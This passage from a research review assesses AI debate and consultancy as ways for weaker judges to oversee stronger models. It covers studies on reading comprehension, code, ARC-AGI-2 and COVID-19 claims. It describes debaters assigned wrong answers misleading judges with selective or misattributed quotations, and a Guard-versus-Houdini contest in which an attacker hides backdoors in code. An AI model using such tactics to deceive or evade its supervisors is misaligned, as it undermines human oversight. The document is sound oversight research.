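| The whole story | at least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

Measured by performance gap recovered, debate closed about 60 per cent of the gap for the model judge. The figure for people depends on what they would have scored after reading the story, which the researchers did not test. If they would have scored 89 per cent, debate closed 97 per cent of the gap, but if they would have scored 100 per cent, it closed 70 per cent. Both estimates use a baseline score of 60 per cent, which comes from a separate set of 24 questions.

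The evidence for debate's advantage over consultancy is stronger. Before the main test, the researchers ran seven smaller experiments with people, using various prompts, models and word limits. Debate did better than consultancy in every experiment that included both. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4 with a 32,000-token limit, as Michael and colleagues had, and did not select for persuasiveness. Selection therefore cannot be the only reason the two studies disagree about model debaters. Different prompts, different judges or chance may also have contributed.

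People's confidence after a debate was a useful guide to their accuracy, unlike the confidence of the combined votes in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. Judges were at least 75 per cent confident in 65 per cent of their verdicts, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right. Combining several judges' verdicts on a debate, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent.

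Model judges had more trouble. They were overconfident, preferred longer arguments and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. Khan and colleagues dealt with this by limiting the length of arguments and judging every debate with the answers in both orders. The models also sometimes accepted unverified quotations, despite instructions not to.

### How a quotation exposes a wrong answer

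In Khan and colleagues' experiment, software searched the story for the exact words a debater had quoted, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. If it found them, it marked the quotation as verified for the judge. Without such a check, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was true, and the judge would have no way to tell.

One debate was about what a girl called Teena does in the first two chapters of a story. In both answers, she is a friend and neighbour of a boy called Eddie and goes on a hike with him. In the correct answer, they look for radioactive minerals, find nothing and have lunch. In the wrong one, Eddie teaches her all about isotopes during the hike.

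The dishonest debater had real passages to quote, because Eddie does explain radioactivity in the story. It quoted him describing how scientists put samples into a pile of uranium to make them radioactive. The honest debater replied that this conversation takes place at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking "if you could explain what a radioisotope is, Eddie". The dishonest debater then quoted more of Eddie's explanation. By the last round, it no longer insisted on when the lesson happened and argued instead that Teena keeps learning throughout the story. The judge chose the correct answer with 85 per cent confidence.

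The software could confirm that Eddie's words were in the story, but not that he said them on the hike. To check that, the judge needed an opponent who had read the story and knew which other line to quote. In a consultancy on the same question, an adviser defending the wrong answer could have used real quotations about both the hike and the lesson on isotopes, and the judge might never have thought to ask whether they happened at the same time.

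A real consultancy about a different story went wrong in this way. The question was why nobody in a small town has heard of Haron Gorka. The correct answer is that he is a visitor from another star, but the consultant had to argue that he is using a false name. It quoted a post office worker and the police, who had never heard of him. The judge asked sensible questions, including whether Gorka might be an alien using an alias and whether any evidence showed that the name was false. The consultant kept returning to the townspeople's ignorance and never quoted a line in which someone describes "visiting every habitable star system from our home near Canopus". The judge chose the wrong answer, with only 55 per cent confidence.

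A judge can sometimes catch a dishonest consultant without help from an opposing debater. In another session, a consultant claimed that a man called Conners was angry because a senator had reprimanded him. The judge asked for a passage showing the reprimand. The consultant could offer only a line about the senator's secretary and admitted the rest was implied, so the judge rejected its answer. The request worked because the claim described a specific event that should have been in the text. A judge would find it harder to notice that a consultant had left out evidence for the other answer.

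### Do more persuasive debaters help the judge?

Khan and colleagues also tested whether debate works better or worse as debaters become more persuasive. They created 20 debaters from four language models by varying how much they selected or revised the arguments, then entered them in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo. Each debater received an Elo rating, as in chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one debater will beat the other. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling was rated 141 points above plain Claude 2.1, which corresponds to winning about 69 per cent of debates between them.

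The researchers then rated each debater separately for arguing the right and wrong sides. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. When each debater argued against a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was more accurate if the debaters had higher ratings. The pattern also held with Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 as the judge. This supports the hope behind debate, that telling the truth gives a debater an advantage that grows with skill.

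Part of the reason may be that stronger debaters used more verified quotations, chose longer ones and made up fewer. Being persuasive in this task partly meant finding good evidence, and the story contains more of it for the right answer. This might not hold for subjects where debaters can win through style or flattery.

Consultancy got worse as the consultants became more persuasive, partly because of how researchers measure it. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge 90 per cent of the time when it defends the right answer and 40 per cent when it defends the wrong one. The judge is then right 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 60 per cent in the second, or 75 per cent overall. If selection raises the consultant's success to 95 and 70 per cent, the judge's accuracy falls to 62.5 per cent. If the consultant always convinces the judge, accuracy falls to 50 per cent. Two copies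 debating each other cannot both win more often, so better arguing does not by itself push accuracy towards 50 per cent.

Khan and colleagues suggest that selection helped the dishonest consultants more because RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers and bad at defending wrong ones. The same training is a reason for caution about the debates, because models sometimes gave up when they had to defend a wrong answer. The researchers chose tempting wrong answers partly to prevent this. If the models were willing and able to deceive, extra skill might help the dishonest side more than the honest side.

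There is less evidence about how debaters' skill affects human judges. In one experiment with 32 new questions, debates between versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 led to lower accuracy than debates between GPT-4 models had. But the two weaker debaters did about equally well with human judges, even though their ratings from model judges were 139 points apart, so people and models evidently don't find the same arguments persuasive.

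### Why the later studies found a benefit

The later studies differed from the 2022 studies in several ways at once. Individual studies tested some of these differences separately, but others appear only in comparisons between studies.

| Difference | Tested separately? | Effect on accuracy in debates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge cannot open the story | No | Unknown |
| More turns | Yes, by Parrish and colleagues with people and Khan and colleagues with model judges | No gain |
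| Quotations from the story | Yes, by Parrish and colleagues with people and Khan and colleagues with model judges | Gain |
| The judge can ask questions | Yes, by Khan and colleagues with people and model judges | No gain |
| More skilled debaters | Yes, by Khan and colleagues with model judges | Gain |

More turns probably did not make the difference. When Khan and colleagues varied the length of debates from one to six rounds, model judges were most accurate after one or two, and weaker judges got worse after that. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that one-turn and two-turn debates between trained debaters were equally useful to judges. People may need more turns than models do. A quarter of the mistaken verdicts on human debates in Michael and colleagues' study came when judges stopped after one round, before either side could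 answer the other. The debaters in that study also never knew which turn would be the last, so the other side might reply to any lie. The writers in 2022 did not face that risk after the second turn.

Questions from the judge seem to have mattered less than one would expect. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. With model judges, allowing questions slightly reduced accuracy. In the earlier debate about P and BPP, by contrast, the honest side lost because the judge said too little to reveal a misunderstanding. Perhaps a reader is less likely to misunderstand a question about a short story.

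Quotations clearly help, but a lack of them does not explain why the early studies found no benefit from debate. In those studies, the arguments included excerpts that the judge could click on to see in the original text.

The debaters' skill is harder to compare. Michael and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4 with people raised judges' accuracy in debates from 78 to 84 per cent and lowered it in consultancies from 80 to 74 per cent, but both changes could be due to chance. The freelancers in 2022 were experienced writers with a financial incentive to win, and their arguments were rated well. They may have been less practised at rebuttal than the student debaters, but nobody gave both groups' arguments to the same judges.

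Access to the story remains a likely explanation. The judges in the two-turn study could find much of the evidence themselves, and they answered correctly about three quarters of the time without any arguments. Michael and colleagues suspected that such judges had little reason to pay attention to the debaters. Their own judges usually started with no idea of the answer, and in 91 per cent of debates their first estimate was between 45 and 55 per cent. None of the four studies tested this explanation by showing the same debates to judges with and without a few minutes' access to the story.

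The studies also used different baselines. In 2022, the baseline was a judge who could see excerpts from both sides. Each writer had picked those excerpts in order to win, so the baseline already included part of a debate. The later studies compared debate with a single adviser who might be hiding the evidence for the other answer. The early finding that arguments add nothing to quotations from two opponents is therefore compatible with the later finding that two opponents are better than one adviser.

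### Does the judge need the arguments at all?

If debate helps judges mainly by showing them quotations, these experiments may show only that debate is a good way to search a text. A judge who learns the answer from the right passage has received information, but not necessarily any help with reasoning.

Khan and colleagues tested this most directly by having GPT-4-Turbo judge debates in which the debaters could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations reduced accuracy because the arguments helped the dishonest side, which matches what Parrish and colleagues had found with people. Khan's team kept the arguments in their main experiment because they make a debate more natural for people to read.

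The human judges also depended on quotations. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on them. In two thirds of the mistaken verdicts on debates, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly.

Many QuALITY questions can be answered from a small part of the story. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for models that read long texts, includes 202 of these questions and found that extracting paragraphs was enough to solve most of them. Readers who checked the original dataset rated 81 per cent of the hard questions as needing at least a long paragraph or two of context, but only 26 per cent as needing a third of the story or more. The human debates in Michael and colleagues' study revealed an average of 3.5 per cent of the story to the judge.

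But the amount of evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because human consultants revealed more of the story (5.8 per cent on average) and their judges were still less accurate. An opponent supplies the passages that a dishonest adviser would leave out. This is still a form of retrieval, but a supervisor needs it when the only available expert may be hiding something.

The evidence that debate improves reasoning is much weaker. In one of Khan and colleagues' debates, the judge had to decide what a man called Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul and the narrator ask each other why they have come to Earth. Paul says he is looking for sources of meat, and the narrator says he is scouting the planet for thrill-seeking tourists. The honest debater quoted the line about meat, while the dishonest one quoted the line about tourists and claimed that Paul says it. Both quotations were real,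 so the judge had to work out who was speaking.

The honest debater said several times that its opponent had confused the speakers, but kept repeating the same quotation. It could have quoted Paul's question to the narrator, or the next line, in which Paul frowns and objects that the tourist business could spoil a lot of good meat. The judge picked the wrong answer with 55 per cent confidence. Khan and colleagues considered the correct answer hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26 per cent of the debates that misled a judge, and dependent on large inferences or guesses beyond the text in 14 per cent.

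The objection therefore seems largely right about what these experiments measured. They show that two opposing debaters can find decisive evidence for a judge who cannot look for it, if the evidence is short enough to quote and the judge can trust the quotation. Testing whether debate also improves reasoning requires giving the judge the same information as the debaters. When Khan and colleagues did this, debate generally did not help.

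## Does debate help when the judge sees everything the debaters see?

When only the debaters can read a story, one well-chosen quotation may settle the question. When the judge can see the whole problem and still can't solve it, the debaters must instead explain their reasoning, and the judge must recognise whether it is sound. Software can confirm that a quotation is real, but there is no equally simple way to confirm an inference. This is a harder test of debate and a more relevant one, since people who can't check a model's complicated code can usually still read all of it.

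Khan and colleagues tried debate without hidden information and found no general benefit, but they used the same model as judge and debater. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that such a judge could have produced the debaters' arguments itself, and they ran a much broader test with judges weaker than the debaters.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Working at Google DeepMind, they took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and reduced every question to two possible answers. The datasets fall into three groups:

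- **Hidden text.** Three sets gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read. These were the QuALITY stories, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and graduate-level science questions from a set called GPQA, for which the debaters could read an expert's explanation of the answer.
- **Text only, nothing hidden.** Five sets gave the judge everything. They included GPQA again, this time without the explanations, along with the MMLU exam questions, school mathematics, logic puzzles, and TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt models to repeat common falsehoods.
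- **Images, nothing hidden.** One set of college-level questions came with pictures that both the debaters and the judge could see.

In the logic puzzles, the judge reads made-up facts, such as "Fae is a cat", and rules, along with a claim about what follows from them. The two answers are chains of reasoning, one valid and the other with some of its statements negated. A careful reader could solve every puzzle without help, so a judge that fails does so because it lacks skill.

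Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. Debates lasted three rounds.

Debate was more accurate than consultancy in all three groups. The comparison with direct answering was much less favourable.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, hidden text | Debate against direct answering, text only, nothing hidden |
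|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma was too weak to benefit much from debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro, as both judge and debater, had no stronger model to learn from. The most relevant judges for oversight are therefore GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which gained little or nothing from debate. GPT-3.5's gain is weak evidence, since with four judges tested, one p-value of 0.037 could easily be due to chance. On the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly either.

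The researchers found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy when they cut the debates from three rounds to one or showed the judge examples of other debates. Choosing the most persuasive of four drafts for each argument did not raise accuracy either. They called this a mildly bad sign for debate as a training method, because selecting persuasive drafts is a simple way to approximate training. Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict, if anything, tended to make it less accurate. Perhaps a weak judge that works through the problem alone makes less use of the better reasoning in the debate.

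They also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to act on it. This is a more serious problem for debate than poor arguing by the honest debater would be.

The other 12 were about TruthfulQA questions and had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued badly, and in two more, the judge focused on only part of the question. One came from a logical error, and the last needed facts from outside the debate.

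Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic, partly because developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates, so a little training as a judge might remove the disadvantage. They did not test this, so their results apply to judges without that training.

### Letting the adviser choose its answer

Debate's win over consultancy means less than it seems to, because consultants with assigned answers are a weak baseline. On the questions with images, consultancy left the judge significantly less accurate than it was with no adviser, so a method can beat this baseline just by reducing the judge's accuracy by less.

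Roger's alternative in *Open consultancy* was to let the adviser pick its own side, and Kenton and colleagues' data indicate how often it would pick the right one. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for its own answer, it was right on 88 per cent of the questions with hidden text, 84 per cent of the text-only questions with nothing hidden, and 71 per cent of the questions with images.

A judge that always agreed with such an adviser would score well but repeat every mistake the adviser made, so Kenton and colleagues looked separately at the questions where the adviser's choice was wrong. They reused existing conversations. For consultancy, they kept those in which the assigned answer happened to match Gemini's own. For *open debate*, they labelled the debater arguing for Gemini's answer as the protagonist and checked how often the judge agreed with it.

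In open consultancy, the judge was about as easily convinced when the consultant chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. In open debate, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones. This fits Khan's objection to Roger that non-experts need to compare two arguments to tell truth from lies.

Catching more errors did not make the judge more accurate overall. With hidden text, open consultancy led to more accurate verdicts than open debate. With nothing hidden, the two were about equal for the strongest judge, and open debate was less accurate for the weaker ones. This can happen because a judge that catches more errors may also reject more correct answers. Suppose an adviser is right on 84 questions out of 100. A judge that catches half of the 16 errors gains eight correct verdicts, but it loses eight if it wrongly rejects about a tenth of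 the 84 correct answers. This potential loss grows with the adviser's accuracy, since there are more correct answers to reject.

The better method then depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In training, approving a wrong answer rewards the model for it, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward, so open debate's caution could justify some loss of accuracy. Someone who only wants a question answered should probably trust the adviser.

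Roger did not think this tested his idea. In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' paper, he wrote that his main uncertainty was whether arguing for what it believes would be the best strategy for a model trained to be as convincing as possible. These consultants had no such training, and they had not really chosen their answers, since the researchers assigned the answers and sorted the sessions afterwards. The result does show that an adviser that wasn't trained to be convincing can mislead a weak judge simply by being wrong.

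### A critic that is free to agree

Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal removed forced advocacy altogether. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, nobody has to defend an answer they would not have given:

1. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem.
2. The same model in a second role, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees that the solution is correct.
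3. Both write two rounds of arguments, at the same time in each round. Neither can change sides, but both can be on the same side.
4. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Debate and consultancy used the same solutions, so any difference in results comes from what the judge read about those solutions. In another version, the judge saw only the problem and the solution.

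The problems came from a set of 976 programming-contest problems and the 120-problem evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. A programming solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected grid exactly.

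Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because most of the solutions were right and a judge could score well by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used *macro-F1*. For each kind of solution, correct and incorrect, this measure first calculates an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

In the F1 score for incorrect solutions, a hit is an incorrect solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct solution that it rejects, and a miss is an incorrect solution that it approves. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so the rarer kind of solution counts as much as the more common one.

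Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves all of them is 80 per cent accurate. Its F1 is 160/180, or 0.89, for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.44. Another judge approves 65 of the 80 good solutions and rejects 15 of the 20 bad ones. It is also 80 per cent accurate, but its F1 scores are 130/150 and 30/50, or 0.87 and 0.60, and its macro-F1 is 0.73. The second judge has a higher macro-F1 because it finds most of the errors, which is a supervisor's job.

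The table shows the five pairs of models. The percentages are the share of problems each model solves alone, and the gains are in macro-F1 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Problems | Debater | Judge | Gain over consultancy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
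| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

Three pairs showed large gains, much clearer than anything Kenton and colleagues had found without hidden text. The other two pairs showed no detectable gain, although the experiment could have missed a benefit of three to five points.

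In the three successful pairs, debate improved on consultancy mainly because the judges approved fewer wrong solutions. With the two Gemini models, wrong approvals fell from 18.3 to 8.3 per cent of all verdicts, and wrong rejections fell slightly. Hearing only the proposer's defence in consultancy had made the judges more willing to approve solutions, right or wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, when it saw solutions without any arguments, rejected many correct ones to puzzles it could not solve itself. The critic's agreement helped it accept them.

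### When does a critic help?

The difference in ability between debater and judge does not explain why two pairs failed. On code, the two models' solo scores differed by 8.5 points in the successful pair and by 8.7 and 13.2 points in the unsuccessful pairs. In all five pairs, the models were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that cannot explain the difference either.

Elasky and colleagues found two factors that did match the results. One was whether the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could by looking at the solution alone. The critic could do this in all three successful pairs. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither judge had much to gain from its critic.

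The other difference was whether the judge checked the critic's claims. Claude Opus read a sample of the transcripts and noted whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program or building a counterexample. In the successful pairs, the judges had done so for at least 88 per cent of correct verdicts, in both consultancy and full debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 per cent of consultancies but only 31 per cent of debates. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 67 to 53 per cent. Once a critic appeared, these judges tended to summarise the two sides.

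In one programming problem, a critique helped the judge find a bug. The program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total. Each node's subtree consists of that node and everything below it. The program rejected totals smaller than the number of nodes, but the smallest possible total is one less than twice the number of nodes. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge reran the examples from the problem statement, saw that they worked and approved the program. After the critic gave the correct lower limit, the judge tried a case that neither debater had mentioned, with three nodes and a requested total of three. It built a tree with a total of five, and the judge rejected the program.

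In a gpt-oss debate, the critic also found a real bug. It correctly said that the program failed when the input was zero, but misreported what the program would print. The judge drew up a table of test cases, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved it with 99 per cent confidence. The judge could have caught this mistake by reading a few lines of code, so more debate would probably not have helped.

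There are good reasons not to treat the two conditions as a general rule. Elasky and colleagues warn that they tested only five pairs, and that the successful pairs were also the most capable ones. Both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot show what happens when the judge checks carefully but the critic has no advantage, or when the critic has an advantage but the judge is careless. The critic's lack of an advantage could by itself explain both failures. The evidence on checking also depends on a single model's reading of the transcripts, which no person verified.

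Another limit is that, in the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after seeing the critic's opinion was within three points of the critic's own. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its opinion directly and got almost the same result. A separate judge is valuable when the critic may be trying to deceive, but these critics were not told to deceive. Most of their mistakes were missed flaws, which are hard for a judge to catch in any case.

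### One critique does most of the work

Elasky and colleagues also tested how much the replies in a debate mattered by giving the judge only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairs, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of full debate. The verdicts in the two formats agreed 94 to 99 per cent of the time. The short version was also cheaper, at about 2 cents per problem for the larger Qwen pair, compared with 6 cents for a full debate.

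This is close to how OpenAI earlier used written critiques to help people check summaries and code. It is also consistent with Kenton and colleagues' finding that extra rounds made no difference. But neither study trained its debaters, and a model might need training to make good use of a reply.

The critic's benefit did not come simply from more text or computing. In a preliminary test on code, Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second consultant that wrote and defended its own solution. This did not significantly help the larger Qwen judge, and it made the smallest one worse. When both consultants defend their own work, neither gives the judge a reason to doubt the other's.

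The size of the gain depended heavily on how the researchers instructed the judge. They originally told it to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test of the program. In response, some judges reported bugs that did not exist. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them, citing an error in one line that a line just above it prevented.

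Elasky and colleagues therefore repeated the judging for the larger Qwen pair with a simpler prompt, and also with a judge as large as the debaters. The table shows debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1 points.

| Judge | Original prompt | Simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +3.3 | +1.9 (not significant) |

Debate's macro-F1 stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 in all four cases, while consultancy's rose from 0.69 to as much as 0.82. About half of the original gain on this pair came from a prompt that made the judge worse at evaluating a solution without a critic. The 7.3 points are a better estimate, and Elasky and colleagues treat them that way. They did not repeat the ARC-AGI-2 experiments with the simpler prompt, so nobody knows whether those gains would shrink too. With gpt-oss, the simpler prompt lowered the scores in every format, and debate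 still had no advantage.

An earlier experiment by the same group shows how a bad answer key can distort such results. On BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, debate had seemed to make judges approve failing programs 90 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent when they saw only the program. The group traced much of the problem to the tasks. One asked for a series of dates from a start date to an end date, with both included. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the tests required nine. Both debaters gave the natural answer and the judge agreed, so all three were marked wrong. An automated review found possible faults in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Kenton and colleagues had similar trouble with ambiguous questions in TruthfulQA, so faulty questions probably explain some of the apparent judging errors in this field.

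### How strong should the judge be?

The repeated verdicts suggest that a critic helps less as the judge's ability approaches the critic's. The larger Qwen judge was already good at spotting wrong solutions, so it had less to gain. Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged itself. At the other extreme, a judge like Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow the arguments. Debate seems to help most between these extremes, when the judge can check a point it would not have found itself.

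That range is hard to predict from general ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that may be due to chance.

Stronger debaters help less when the judge sees everything they see. Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters of different strength and found that all of them did better when arguing for the correct answer. On tasks with hidden text, more persuasive debaters also led to more accurate verdicts, as Khan and colleagues had reported. With nothing hidden, the judge can read the problem and depends less on what the debaters choose to reveal. On those tasks, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy varied less.

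Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the outcome changes with the strength of both sides. They treat oversight as a contest between a *Guard*, which supervises, and a *Houdini*, which tries to get past it. In their debates, the judge was the Guard and the debaters were the Houdini. They gave each model an Elo rating in each role and compared it with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. If the ratings in a contest are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

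$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

With equal ratings the chance is 50 per cent. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, it falls to 1 in 11.

On TruthfulQA, where no text was hidden, models with greater general capability were better judges, but they were not much better at misleading a judge as debaters. Engels and colleagues found this promising because it suggests that a capable judge could still judge well when debaters are very persuasive. But a stronger model in this set-up argued for both the truth and the falsehood, so its extra skill on the two sides may have cancelled out. The experiment used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one of them the judge's ability also made hardly any difference.

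Debate looked better than some other forms of oversight. In another contest, an attacker (the "Houdini") hid a backdoor in a program and a supervisor (the "Guard") tried to detect it, and general ability helped the attacker more than the supervisor.

Engels and colleagues then calculated the chance of success if developers used oversight in a chain, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the supervisor, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 51 per cent. Even with the best number of steps, the calculated chance of success was below 52 per cent when the final system was 400 points stronger than the first supervisor, and it fell further for larger gaps. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest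 success rate of the four contests at a given gap.

These percentages come from lines fitted to simple games, not from measurements of a real chain. They assume that the lines continue and that one failure ruins the whole chain. Still, the calculation gives a reason to doubt that an advantage debate has at today's small gaps would hold at much larger ones.

### Resolving the disagreement first

If weak judges cannot follow an argument between experts, the experts can try to resolve it themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrow this idea from human mediation. Two models start with different answers to a question. In each of up to five turns, they identify the *crux*, the premise or step on which they disagree. Each then reconsiders the evidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they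 agree, and a weaker judge reads the conversation and gives a final answer.

The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that only one of the two advisers initially answered correctly. The advisers were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B.

| What the judge had | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
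|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Both models' arguments, no interaction | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Cooperative resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| For comparison: the better adviser's own first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Cooperation beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. After a debate, the judges scored no better than the 50 per cent they would have got by tossing a coin, since one of the two advisers was always right. That makes chance a better reference point than the judges' low scores without help, which make debate look useful. The judges did better after reading the same models' arguments separately, which suggests that the exchange itself confused them.

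The advantage of cooperation depended on the judge's ability. In a further test with GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the judges by how well they did alone. Cooperation was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 points worse for the middle ones and 2.8 points worse for the strongest. Judges with enough ability could apparently benefit from open conflict between the advisers.

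Cooperation helped weak judges largely because it left them few decisions to make. The advisers agreed on at least 96 per cent of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The final accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the agreed answer was correct. When the advisers were GPT-4o and Claude, they often agreed on a wrong answer, and the judge would have done better by always copying Claude.

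Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model would defeat both methods. But debate is meant for cases where that assumption may fail. In a debate, a dishonest adviser at least faces an opponent who keeps arguing. In a cooperative discussion, it only has to persuade the other adviser, and then the judge will almost certainly accept the result.

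## Does debate correct people's mistaken beliefs or exploit their biases?

The judges in the QuALITY studies usually had no idea of the answer before a debate began, but on many questions people already have an opinion, which may be wrong. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that if Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. Psychologists call this *belief bias*, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion rather than whether it is valid. Following a single line of argument makes the problem worse, because Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Since the debaters agree on these premises, neither argues for them.

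Irving and colleagues suggested five remedies:

- Take a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges.
- Give more weight to better judges. Psychologists had partly predicted people's belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
- Change the instructions or the conditions. Telling people to focus on knowledge instead of belief can raise their scores on science tests, while studies of time pressure disagreed about its effect.
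- Find out which questions people cannot judge with confidence.
- Teach people to judge better, or let them practise.

They also expected skilled debaters to try to change the judge's biases, which would help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise. They proposed testing debate on a subject where people's unaided answers are biased, to see whether longer debates reduce the bias.

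### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. They screened 650 people and selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles.

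Each judge gave an answer and a confidence level, then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, which was randomly assigned an answer. The models could cite reference sources, and the judge could ask questions. Afterwards the judge answered again.

| Judges | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 56.0% |
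| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Across both groups, judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time after a debate and 60.0 per cent after a consultancy, a significant difference. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in each group, but consultancy lowered it for mainstream judges and raised it for sceptical ones. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore 15.2 points for mainstream judges and only 4.7 for sceptical ones, a gap that Rahman and colleagues stress. The 4.7-point lead could be due to chance (p = 0.2), and so could the gap between the two leads (p = 0.13).

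The sceptical judges' first answers were nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges'. The judges' general views had little effect on how well they judged these particular claims, so comparing the two groups is a poor test of whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs. Comparing judges by their initial confidence in a wrong answer is more informative. Judges corrected a wrong answer 62 per cent of the time when they began the debate less than 40 per cent confident in it, but only 33 per cent of the time when they began at least 70 per cent confident.

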